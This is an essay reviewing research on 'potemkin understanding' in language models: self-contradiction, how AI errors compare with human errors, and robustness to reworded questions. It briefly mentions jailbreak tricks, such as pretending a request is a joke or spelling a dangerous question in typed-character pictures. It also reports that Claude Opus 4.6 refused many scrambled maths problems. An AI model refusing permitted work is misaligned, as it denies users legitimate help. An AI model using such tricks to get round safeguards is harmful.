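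Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. In a simulation, they required a model to define a concept and also classify up to four examples correctly. They then counted the model as understanding the concept if it classified ten further examples correctly. The score rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four added examples, a gain they regard as modest.

However, ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard. Someone who understands a concept but gets one example in twenty wrong will meet it only 60 per cent of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. If every concept were equally hard, a score of 0.40 would correspond to about 91 per cent accuracy on single examples. So a model that passes the longer test will usually apply the concept correctly, but not reliably. Whether that is good enough depends on how serious a mistake would be.

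### The missing human comparison

Mancoridis and colleagues did not give their tasks to people. The plain-language summary of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* says any human with true understanding would easily handle these simpler tasks, but the paper supports this only with examples, which the researchers chose to illustrate mistakes that people would not typically make. The examples show that some of the models' mistakes are strange, but not how many of them are, or how often a person who can define "Pareto optimality" would fail to fill in the table.

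Benchmark papers often omit a comparison with people. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counts 146 papers that compare models with people and 305 that do not. The omission matters more here than it would elsewhere, because the main claim is that a correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person, and the experiment tested only models.

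People find it harder to apply knowledge than to state it, so we should expect some gap between the two in any test-taker. The gap also persists in newer tests of models. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark, uses sets of questions that need the same knowledge but increasingly demanding application of it. On 30 matched sets, none of the eight models did better at the highest level of application than at the middle one. Even when models were given the necessary knowledge, accuracy at the highest level ranged from 62.7 to 94.3 per cent across models. Students lose marks in open-book exams in much the same way, so this gap alone does not show that models make non-human kinds of errors.

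I don't know the exact human failure rate, but the argument doesn't require it to be zero. If people who could define these concepts failed 5 per cent of the classification tasks and models failed 27 per cent, a correct definition would still be much weaker evidence about a model than about a person. If people failed 20 per cent, the result would be better evidence about the tasks than about the models.

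### Models that reject their own answers

A model might fail these tasks because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept, or because it has no settled idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five true and five false examples of each concept. They then asked the same model, in a separate query, whether each example was a true instance. A model contradicts itself if, for example, it produces a pair of words as a slant rhyme and then classifies the pair as not a slant rhyme.

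The average incoherence score was 0.22. This figure is also doubled, so models gave inconsistent answers about 11 per cent of the time. Scores varied greatly between models. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.02 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. On game theory, Claude's answers contradicted its own examples slightly more than half of the time, which is worse than chance.

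The two models with the lowest scores reason at length before they answer, so they can check an example before offering it. A person who writes a sonnet in a hurry may also notice on rereading that a line doesn't scan. Much of the incoherence may therefore have come from answering without checking, and models that reason first may already avoid most of it. But models with little incoherence still failed many tasks. DeepSeek-R1 failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks, compared with 36 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company that does not reason first. Gemini 2.0, which contradicted itself only about 5 per cent of the time, failed 41 per cent of the generation tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues attribute potemkins largely to incoherence, but that explanation does not fit these models well.

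They also devised an automated test that needs no human labels. A model first answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If it answers correctly, it writes five new questions on the same concept and answers them. It also writes a second version of each answer with a subtle mistake added. The same model then grades all of the answers, and each grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. The average potemkin rate was 0.62. This rate is again doubled, so about 31 per cent of the grades differed from the expected ones.

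In the paper's example, a Claude model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather, and correctly answered that the two people were third cousins. But when the model graded this answer, it marked the answer wrong.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the 0.62 a lower bound. They argue that if the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and both show a misunderstanding. If it accepts a bad answer, the test misses the error, so the true rate can only be higher. This argument has two problems. A wrong answer or grade can come from a slip in arithmetic or an ambiguous question, so it need not show that the model misunderstands the concept. The argument also does not cover the deliberately flawed answers, where the test counts a potemkin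 if the model *accepts* the answer. A model that approved of everything would get half of the grades wrong and receive a rate of 1, even if its only weakness was failing to notice subtle mistakes.

The two automated measures also rank the models differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were by far the most incoherent, but their potemkin rates on the grading test, 0.46 and 0.36, were among the lowest. Gemini 2.0 was one of the more coherent models but had the highest rate, 0.86. If both tests measured a general failure to grasp concepts, their rankings should be much closer.

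*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a larger study of self-disagreement, with ten models, 491 concepts and 3,951 comparisons. The researchers corrected each kind of test for its own level of chance agreement, which is better than doubling every result. Consistency depended on the kind of test as well as on the model. In one case, Gemini 2.5 wrote an example about the six-yard line on a football pitch, then said it lacked some of the attributes the model had just listed for it. Models newer than those in the original experiment can evidently still contradict themselves, but an evaluator can infer little from a single incoherence score about how a model will do on a different test.

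### What newer models do

Nobody appears to have rerun the 32-concept benchmark on models from 2026. The closest substitute is *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), which adapted the idea to ARC, a well-known set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5.

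Besides solving the puzzle in the usual way, a model had to write a computer program that carries out the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids follow it, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. The program replaces the definition as the keystone, and it is a much better one because a model cannot pass by reciting a familiar sentence and the researchers can check the program by running it on hundreds of grids.

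The models solved 63 to 89 per cent of 400 public puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five additional tests on only 21 to 58 per cent. Some of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model with an independent 85 per cent chance of passing each of five tests will pass all of them only 44 per cent of the time. The models passed all five 7 to 19 percentage points more often than they would have if their results on each test were independent, because some puzzles are easier than others on every test.

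The change in the models' ranking is harder to dismiss. Kimi was the worst of the five at ordinary puzzle-solving, with 63 per cent to MiniMax's 73 per cent, but it passed all five tests on 39 per cent of the puzzles, while MiniMax did so on only 21 per cent. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, the image programs' scores fell but their order stayed the same. On these puzzles, an evaluator who used the standard score to decide which of two models better understood the rules would sometimes choose the wrong one.

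Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new puzzles, on which the models passed all five tests only 1 to 8 per cent of the time. Most of these failures were not potemkin understanding. The models wrote a correct program for only 6 to 25 per cent of the new puzzles, so in most cases they had also failed the keystone question, and an examiner would not have thought that they understood.

In the more relevant cases, a model's program was correct on the puzzle's own examples but its answer on another test was wrong. On the public puzzles, only 21 per cent of those wrong answers agreed with the model's program. Beger and colleagues take this as direct evidence of a potemkin-like failure, but a low figure was almost inevitable, because a wrong answer can agree with a program only where the program is wrong too. The figure does show that few of these mistakes came from consistently applying a slightly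 wrong rule; in most of them, the model had written down the right rule and did not follow it.

This study has no proper human comparison either. Beger and colleagues kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three team members could solve it in the usual way, but they did not measure how well people do on the other five tests. Many people who can solve such puzzles could not write the program. The models mostly ran on low reasoning settings, and stronger models have come out since.

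Repeated runs suggest a simpler explanation for many of the failures, which is that GPT-5.4's performance on the same puzzle varies from one attempt to the next. In two runs over the same 400 puzzles, it passed all five tests on 185 and 188 of them, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. Beger and colleagues then took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and tried ten fresh versions of the tests on each. It failed at least once on 15 of the 20.

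They also compared two ways to use five questions on these 20 puzzles. Giving GPT-5.4 each of the five tests once exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, and giving it one of the tests five times exposed a failure in 20.2 per cent. Without the test that asks for a new pair of grids, the figures were almost equal, at 15.0 and 14.4 per cent. Using different tests helped a little, but an evaluator could have found most of these failures by repeating the same question.

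## How AI errors compare with human errors

Mancoridis and colleagues tested only models, so their results cannot show how much the models' mistakes differ from people's. Other researchers have given people and AI systems the same questions and compared what each got wrong.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI errors differ greatly from human ones. They say people make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. In their view, a language model's mistakes are scattered across topics and come without such a warning. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and would sound equally confident both times.

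The essay gives examples but no measurements, and Schneier and Sanders concede that AI and human errors are alike in several ways. Rewording a question can change a model's answer completely, but pollsters know that it changes people's answers too. Some tricks that get models to break their rules, such as claiming that a request is only a joke, also work on people. Others would not, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of typed characters, which has gotten models to answer.

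### Whether the same questions are hard

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared people and models on ARC, the coloured-grid puzzles that Beger and colleagues also used. They had answers from more than 1,700 people. They gave 400 of the puzzles, ten times each, to two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS at low, medium and high reasoning effort, for a total of four model configurations.

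The correlation between the puzzle success rates of people and each model configuration was between 0.30 and 0.34, while the configurations correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings of the puzzles from easiest to hardest were identical, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

Three of the six pairs of configurations compare GPT-OSS with itself, which raises some of the figures between models, but even the lowest is well above the human figures. Overall ability doesn't explain the difference either. GPT-OSS at low effort solved 25 per cent of the puzzles and Qwen solved 81 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for people on a first attempt, yet both models correlated about equally weakly with people.

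School exams give similar results. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) used 1,053 multiple-choice questions from an American national assessment and from Cambridge reading tests for learners of English. For each question, it compared the share of people who answered correctly with the probability that each of 18 models gave to the correct option. The correlations were highest on intermediate-level Cambridge questions, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, several models were more confident when the question was harder for the children. The models resembled one another far more than they resembled people, even across companies. All the models are small or old by now, and the study measured their confidence instead of counting their failures.

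Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to estimate how hard exam questions were for students. The estimates correlated with the students' results at only 0.28 on average, and agreed more with one another than with those results. However, the study tested how well models judge what students find difficult, which does not tell us which questions the models would get wrong themselves.

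Li and colleagues provide better evidence in the same study by having the models answer the questions too. They ranked the questions by how many models failed them and compared this ranking with the students' results. The correlation was 0.13 for the American medical licensing exam, about 0.3 for two reading tests and 0.39 for the mathematics part of the SAT, a college admission test. The medical figure is so low partly because the models made few mistakes. For 76 per cent of the medical questions, at least nine in ten models answered correctly, so most of the questions differed little in how many models failed them.

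The mismatch was also almost entirely on questions that were hard for students and easy for models. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70 per cent were easy for nearly all of the models. Questions that most models failed made up only 0 to 1.3 per cent of the easiest third, depending on the exam. This gives some support, at least on written exams, to treating success on hard questions as evidence that a model can answer easier ones. It also counts against the picture of a model that solves calculus problems but gets simple facts wrong, such as whether cabbages eat goats.

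However, an evaluator usually has to judge a single model. These figures include only questions that most of the 21 models failed, so they would not show a strange weakness that only one model had.

Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, found a weakness of this sort. Their test has 21 multiple-choice questions about relative motion and works like the Force Concept Inventory. It was not online when they ran the study, so the models could not have memorised it. They gave each question 30 times to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and compared the answers with those of 267 first-year physics students. The students averaged 62 per cent, GPT-5.2 73 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash 97 per cent.

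In one question, a drone flies straight across a river just as a boat passes along it, and the student must say how fast the drone moves as seen from the boat. The drone moves faster as seen from the boat than from a bridge, because the boat's motion adds a sideways part to the drone's velocity. About 84 per cent of the students got this right, but GPT-5.2 got it wrong all 30 times. Its written explanations show that it misread the drone's path in the drawing as slanting along the river, then applied the correct physics to that path. More reasoning barely helped. Yet GPT-5.2 did better than the students on a question about a pendulum in free fall, which only 31 per cent of them answered correctly. An examiner who assumed that anyone who could answer the pendulum question could also answer the drone question would have been right about most students but wrong about GPT-5.2. The assumption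 would have been safe for Gemini 3 Flash, which got the drone question right 93 per cent of the time.

In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models graded children's short written answers. How hard a grading task was for human experts did not predict how well the models did, and some of the tasks easiest for people were hardest for models. But there were only ten tasks, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect.

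People and models seem to be closest in everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with two possible endings. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Gemma-4-12b, the model that matched people best, had trouble with the same types of scenario, and its average scores correlated with people's at 0.89. People and Gemma were also inconsistent in similar ways. When the scenario was about coffee, 79 per cent of people realised that it would get colder, but when it was about stew, fewer than 1 per cent did. Across 96 such variations, Gemma's answers correlated with people's at 0.40.

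The figure of 0.89 overstates how closely the models resemble people, since it comes from the best match among 46 and from averages over whole types of scenario. Some of these answers may also not be mistakes. People usually mention a stove for a reason, so a listener might sensibly assume that Ali means to heat the stew. But a shared assumption is still a similarity, and there is some evidence about where it comes from. Switching off the parts of Gemma that respond most to specific content, such as which object is on the table, made its answers much less like people's. Switching off the parts that respond to abstract relations had a smaller effect.

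The most accurate models were less human-like because they avoided mistakes that people often made. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 87, while people scored 71. As models improve, the order of difficulty for them will probably move further from the order for people, even on tasks where the two used to be close.

The claim that AI errors are unlike human errors holds up fairly well for which questions are harder than others. The questions that are hard for people and for models do overlap, more for ordinary written questions than for puzzles and diagrams, but models tend to resemble one another more than they resemble people. Some short safety tests make use of this similarity among models.

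### Rebuilding wrong answers as programs

Two test-takers can fail different questions and still make the same kinds of mistake. To compare kinds of mistake, LeGris and colleagues used Brown and Burton's idea that a wrong answer often comes from a slightly altered version of a correct procedure.

The researchers start with a program that solves a puzzle correctly, written in a small programming language with 160 operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape. They show a version of Google's Gemini this program, the puzzle and one wrong answer that a person or model gave. Gemini gets 15 attempts to make the program produce that wrong answer by changing up to eight lines. The researchers then run each altered program and keep it only if its output matches the wrong answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in all but the smallest grids.

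In one puzzle, the solver must colour every shape blue except the least common one, which should be red. People's most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red. A program altered to pick the rightmost shape gives the same answer. It also solves the first two of the puzzle's three worked examples, but not the third. People who gave this answer may have found a rule that fitted the first two examples and stopped checking.

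The results for people and models were similar in several ways:

| | Puzzles solved | Wrong answers rebuilt | Rebuilt errors that relied on the wrong feature | How well a classifier told them from human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 52% | 45% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 51% | 64% | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 54% | 62% | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 59% | 49% | 0.68–0.69 |
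| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 63% | 43% | 0.74–0.77 |

LeGris and colleagues could reproduce about half of the wrong answers from both people and models. This is very unlikely to be luck, because there are so many ways to fill in a grid wrongly. More than 16 million single-line changes to the correct programs reproduced only 26 per cent of the human errors on the same puzzles.

The most common type of error was also the same for people and all four configurations. In this type, the solver does the right thing but bases it on the wrong feature, for example by picking a shape for its position instead of its rarity. The table's percentages are not exactly comparable, because the human figure covers all the rebuilt errors on the 400 puzzles, while the models' figures cover only the 56 puzzles that people and every configuration got wrong at least once.

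People and models both tended to follow rules simpler than the correct one. On the 400 puzzles, the programs rebuilt from human errors were about 14 per cent shorter than the correct programs, after allowing for the method's tendency to shorten programs. On the 56 shared puzzles, the figure ranged from 12 per cent for Qwen to 29 per cent for GPT-OSS at low effort, so the weaker configurations simplified more.

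The last column shows scores for classifiers that LeGris and colleagues trained to tell model errors from human ones. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the classifier always rated a model's error as more machine-like than a person's error on the same puzzle. Scores were around 0.6, not reliably better than chance, for the two configurations that solved more puzzles than people did. Errors from the two weaker configurations were easier to recognise.

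This is weaker evidence of likeness than it seems. The classifiers saw only how often each operation appeared in a rebuilt program compared with the correct one, a crude description of a mistake. They also had only about 200 errors to learn from for each of the stronger configurations, compared with 714 and 991 for the weaker ones. Some differences appeared even in these counts. Between 10 and 16 per cent of the models' errors involved an extra arithmetic step, such as doubling a number, compared with about 5 per cent of people's. People more often left out a single drawing or colouring step.

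The more serious problem is that the comparison covers only the errors that the researchers could rebuild. The strangest errors are presumably the hardest to produce by changing a few lines of a correct program, so many of them would be in the half that the researchers could not rebuild. Some model failures never reached this stage because the response was unfinished or contained no valid grid. This was true of 411 of the 1,153 wrong responses from GPT-OSS at high effort. The human participants filled in a grid on a screen, so they could hardly fail in that way.

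A program rebuilt from a wrong answer also describes that answer without showing how the solver reached it. In Beger and colleagues' experiments, models often wrote a correct program for a puzzle and then gave an answer that did not follow it. LeGris and colleagues could perhaps reconstruct a faulty rule from such an answer, even though the model had the right rule and failed to use it.

### Which wrong answers people and models choose

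Multiple-choice tests are less favourable to the idea that people and models make the same mistakes. In Tufino and colleagues' physics test, there were six questions on which at least one model chose the same wrong option in 40 per cent or more of its runs. The table gives the most popular wrong option for each, with the share of all answers that it received:

| Question | Students | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
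|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone seen from a boat | B (9%) | C (100%) | C (40%) | C (7%) |
| Liquid on a smooth slope | A (30%) | E (93%) | never wrong | never wrong |
| Liquid on a rough slope | C (24%) | A (70%) | D (43%) | D (27%) |
| Pendulum in free fall | A (27%) | B (40%) | never wrong | never wrong |
| Question 20 | A (42%) | B (47%) | B (87%) | B (3%) |
| Orbital motion | A (10%) | D (57%) | never wrong | never wrong |

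No model's most common wrong answer matched the students' on any of these questions. On two of them, all three models had the same most common wrong answer, which differed from the students'. The models' most common wrong answers did match the students' on some other questions, but only on those the models rarely got wrong.

Säuberli and colleagues found similar results on school exams. They tested whether the models' probabilities predicted which wrong options people chose. Only a few very large models, on one set of questions, clearly beat a baseline that treated all wrong options as equally tempting.

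These results are compatible with those from the grid puzzles because the error categories in the puzzle results are so broad. Someone who picks the rightmost shape and someone who picks the largest both rely on the wrong feature, but a question that exposes one mistake may miss the other. The physics students' mistakes come mostly from wrong ideas about motion, while the models' come mostly from misreading drawings, so the wrong options that reveal what a student believes are much less informative about a model.

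### How labels for errors can mislead

These comparisons also depend on how researchers sort the errors. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) tried to measure how often models notice an important detail in a mathematics problem and later drop or misuse it, across 12 models and 11 languages. Another AI system, Claude Sonnet 5, checked each answer for evidence of this and other types of failure. At first, dropping a detail seemed to be the most common failure in every model.

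But half of the 1,546 failures showed evidence of more than one type of error, and the procedure gave each failure the first label that fitted. When Beesetty changed the order of the labels, the share of failures labelled as dropped details ranged from 26 to 76 per cent. A share reported from only one order would therefore be misleading about the models, because it depends on an arbitrary choice.

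Beesetty then asked native speakers of all 11 languages to judge 179 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they agreed with Sonnet 5 at 0.93 on whether the final answer was correct, but at only 0.09 on whether the model had dropped a detail. A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.66 on dropped details, which suggests that the category was clear enough to use. The instructions mattered most, since Sonnet 5's agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 when it received the same instructions as the people.

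Some of the failures came from translation errors rather than from the models. In two of the problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the fact that one owner's puppies had spots. For one of these problems, the Bengali responses gave 11 per cent, which was correct for the problem as translated, but the answer key listed 89 per cent. Sonnet 5 found a dropped detail in 27 of the 32 responses to these translations, while the two groups of native speakers found one in only 4 and 8. A researcher who relied on the labels could easily have concluded that models have a peculiar weakness in Bengali.

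Tufino and colleagues nearly had the same problem. The English version of one physics question used the word "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity. GPT-5.2 got the question wrong in 97 per cent of its runs, although 87 per cent of students had answered it correctly. When "comoving" was changed to "attached", the model was right 80 per cent of the time.

LeGris and colleagues also used an AI system to label errors, and it had to choose one type for each program. They tested their procedure on 148 errors they had created themselves, so they knew the correct labels. It gave the right label in 65 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on how many lines Gemini could change. The finding that human and model errors have the same most common type is probably reliable, because the same system labelled both, but the exact percentages are much less reliable.

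### Whether the same mistake comes back

Human mistakes are only moderately consistent. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people and later repeated questions that they had got wrong. A person who got a question wrong the first time had nearly four times the odds of getting it wrong the second time as someone who had got it right. People did not always repeat their mistakes, but they did so too often for the mistakes to be just lapses of attention. VanLehn's pupils also sometimes changed bugs in the middle of a test.

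Tufino and colleagues conclude that models' errors are more consistent than students', since a model that gets a question wrong usually gives the same wrong answer, while students' wrong answers are spread over several options. But this compares 30 runs of one model with single answers from 267 students, so the spread among students shows how much people differ from one another, not how much one person varies. One student who answered the same question 30 times might also choose the same wrong option every time.

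Even within the physics test, the models' consistency varied a great deal. GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong answer to the drone question in all 30 runs, while Gemini 3 Pro divided its answers to that question among three options. On the pendulum question, GPT-5.2 was right in 60 per cent of runs.

Models look less consistent when they have to produce an answer instead of choosing one. After LeGris and colleagues removed near-misses and simple copies, 575 wrong grids remained from Qwen's ten attempts at each puzzle, and 457 of these were different from one another. Some of them may have come from the same faulty rule, applied with a small slip. Still, it was fairly unusual for the model to repeat a wrong answer exactly. Most safety tests are open-ended, so in this respect they resemble the grid puzzles more than the physics questions.

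Without a comparison that asks the same people and the same models the same questions several times, it isn't clear that models are generally less consistent than people. A model's consistency clearly varies between questions, and an evaluator can measure it by running each item many times. Examiners can rarely do this with people, who get tired and remember their earlier answers.

### Strange errors can still have patterns

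Schneier and Sanders claim that AI errors are unlike human errors and that these errors come at seemingly random times. The second claim, if true, would be much worse for testing, because an examiner can look for strange mistakes only if they follow some pattern.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, found more of a pattern in language models' errors than in people's. They compared 224 solutions from high-school students' mathematics exams with 224 that language models wrote for the same 14 problems. Experts marked the mistakes in both sets. A program then turned each faulty passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings.

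The models' mistakes were closer to their nearest neighbours (an average distance of 0.11) than the students' mistakes were (0.18). They also formed more distinct groups, scoring 0.52 compared with the students' 0.33 on a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones. If this holds more widely, a catalogue of models' mistakes might be easier to compile than one of students' mistakes.

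One reason for caution is that Mao and colleagues told the models to play students, so some of the mistakes may reflect a model's idea of a typical bad student. When Li and colleagues told models to answer exam questions as weak students, the models' accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point, which suggests that such instructions may do little. But those questions were multiple-choice, and a model that writes out a whole solution has more room to act the part. Models also tend to write more uniformly than teenagers do, which could bring their mistakes closer together in this kind of analysis. Since all 14 problems are mathematical, the study cannot test whether models' errors are scattered across different subjects.

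AI graders were also more accurate on the models' solutions than on the students'. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong by at least two points on 29 per cent of the students' solutions but on only 13 per cent of the models'. When the researchers rewrote 72 of the badly graded student solutions in a standard style, 89 per cent still got a badly wrong grade. So untidy presentation is probably not the main reason students' work is harder for these systems to grade.

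Schneier and Sanders's claim that models give little warning of their mistakes is better supported. Li and colleagues tested whether models gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions they got wrong. On a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one, the models averaged 0.56, and GPT-5 scored highest at 0.67. However, the models were estimating how hard the questions would be for students, and they could see the correct answers. They might give more warning if asked how sure they were of their own answers.

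The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI errors are unlike human errors much better than the claim that they lack structure. GPT-5.2's mistake about the drone was strange but perfectly repeatable, and other questions with similar drawings would probably expose it. The same goes for the wrong options that all three physics models tended to choose. But to write questions that catch such patterns, evaluators would have to start from models' mistakes, because a list of human misconceptions would leave many of them out.

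Researchers cataloguing AI errors would also have to work quickly, because a model can be withdrawn within months. Brown and Burton's successors could spend years on their catalogue because each new class of children made much the same mistakes as the last. Tufino and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 3 Pro that Google withdrew less than four months after its release. They had not yet repeated their experiment at a different setting, so they had to use the model's successor.

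## What small changes to a question reveal

Evaluators can look for strange errors that nobody has catalogued by taking a question a model answered correctly, changing something that should not affect the answer, and asking again. Researchers call such a change a perturbation. Anyone who can work out 52 − 27 can still do it when the question is about sheep or contains a typing error. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) expresses the requirement as f(x) = f(T(x)), where f is the model, x is the question, and T is a change that keeps the question's meaning. A reliable model should give the same answer to both versions.

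Changing a question slightly directly tests whether a correct answer shows understanding, because someone who understands the question should also answer the altered version correctly. A model that passes the original but fails the altered version either made a slip or never understood the question, and the evaluator can discover this without knowing what the misunderstanding is. Passing both is weaker evidence of understanding, because both versions may fail to expose the same misunderstanding.

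### One version or twenty

Suppose a model fails on one in ten rewordings of a question. If a test uses a single version picked at random, the model will pass 90 per cent of the time. With k versions picked independently, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 0.41 for five versions, 0.65 for ten and 0.88 for twenty.

This calculation assumes that the versions are independent. If the twenty versions are four styles with five near-copies of each, and the model passes or fails a whole style at once, the evaluator has only four chances to catch a failure. The probability of catching one then falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

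Researchers summarise such results in two ways. Average accuracy is the share of all versions that a model gets right. Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions for which the model gets every version right. If a model has an independent 95 per cent chance of answering each version correctly, its average accuracy is 95 per cent however many versions there are, but its worst-case accuracy is 77 per cent with five versions and 36 per cent with twenty. A worst-case figure therefore means little without the number of versions.

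In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models problems from three benchmarks, each reworded about 20 times on average. On school arithmetic, Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4 per cent of the problems as originally worded, 38.2 per cent in every wording, and 99.2 per cent in at least one. If Phi-4's failures were spread evenly, getting just one rewording in every fifteen or twenty wrong would be enough to cause the drop to 38.2 per cent.

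How evaluators should summarize results across different wordings of a question depends on who will choose the wording. If ordinary users will, evaluators can test random rewordings to estimate how often those users will get a bad answer. Someone who wants a model to misbehave can keep trying, so the worst case matters more. Evaluators imitate this person with an adversarial search, using the result of each attempt to choose the next. A successful search proves that a failure exists, but not that ordinary users will encounter it often.

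### From altered images to altered arithmetic

The best-known early examples came from researchers searching for small changes that would make a model fail. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labelled correctly and added a faint pattern that people cannot see. The classifier then labelled the picture a gibbon with more than 99 per cent confidence. Developers have since made classifiers harder to fool by training them on such images, though this often makes them somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs.

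In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a language model can recall a fact in one direction but not the other. GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 per cent of the time, but only 33 per cent of the time when given the parent's name and asked for the child's. Training on reversed text has since reduced the problem. Even the original models could usually reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so the weakness was mostly in recalling facts from training. People also find some facts easier to recall in one direction.

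GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published in October 2024, is closer to an ordinary test. It turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates, so that the names and numbers could vary while the reasoning stayed the same. Models did worse on the new versions. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent when a problem included one extra clause that looked relevant but wasn't. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) found that a later group of models also lost accuracy on GSM-Symbolic. But some GSM-Symbolic versions are harder because they add one or two steps of reasoning, so a lower score on those is not evidence of misunderstanding.

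In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) ran 4,473 new tests on the same 100 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, solved 98 per cent of the original problems. It scored about 97 per cent both when the problems were paraphrased and when irrelevant sentences were added, on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash did almost as well, while the older GPT-4o-mini fell from 89 to 68 per cent when irrelevant sentences were added. The two stronger models had largely lost the old weakness. However, Golsefid's irrelevant sentences may have been easier to ignore than Apple's tempting clauses, and the original problems had been public for years.

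Golsefid also made some of the problems impossible, so that the right response was to point this out. When a problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini pointed it out only 7 to 8 per cent of the time. Otherwise they mostly did the arithmetic and gave a number. Unlike a perturbation, this kind of change *should* alter the answer. Evaluators need both kinds of test, since a model that ignored every change would score perfectly on perturbations alone.

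### What newer models still get wrong

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways. The table gives the accuracy each model lost, in percentage points, from the most damaging change of each kind:

| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
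| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to any model's performance except that of GPT-5, which was running with almost no reasoning. Typing errors hurt all the models, and the stronger ones suffered nearly as much as the weaker ones. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases may be easy because another language model wrote them, in the standard prose that models handle well. If so, tests that use an AI system's random rewordings would understate how much real users' wording affects performance.

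More reasoning helps in some tests but not much in others. The most damaging typing errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 2.8 points when it answered directly and by 2.4 points when it reasoned step by step. In Faghih and colleagues' experiments, Alibaba's Qwen3 models were more consistent when they were larger or reasoned for longer.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used much harsher changes. It rearranged problems from a difficult American mathematics contest in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words, and told each model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 3 per cent of its accuracy on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8 per cent. Two of the open models lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, mainly because it refused to work on many of the scrambled problems.

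By spring 2026, the best models could mostly handle changes to questions that would have made earlier models fail. This is good evidence against the idea that their success in mathematics depends on familiar wording, but it doesn't rule out weaknesses that averages hide. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about tissue slides. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8 to 23 per cent of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy, because the gains and losses cancelled out. A patient's diagnosis could therefore depend on how the doctor phrased the question.

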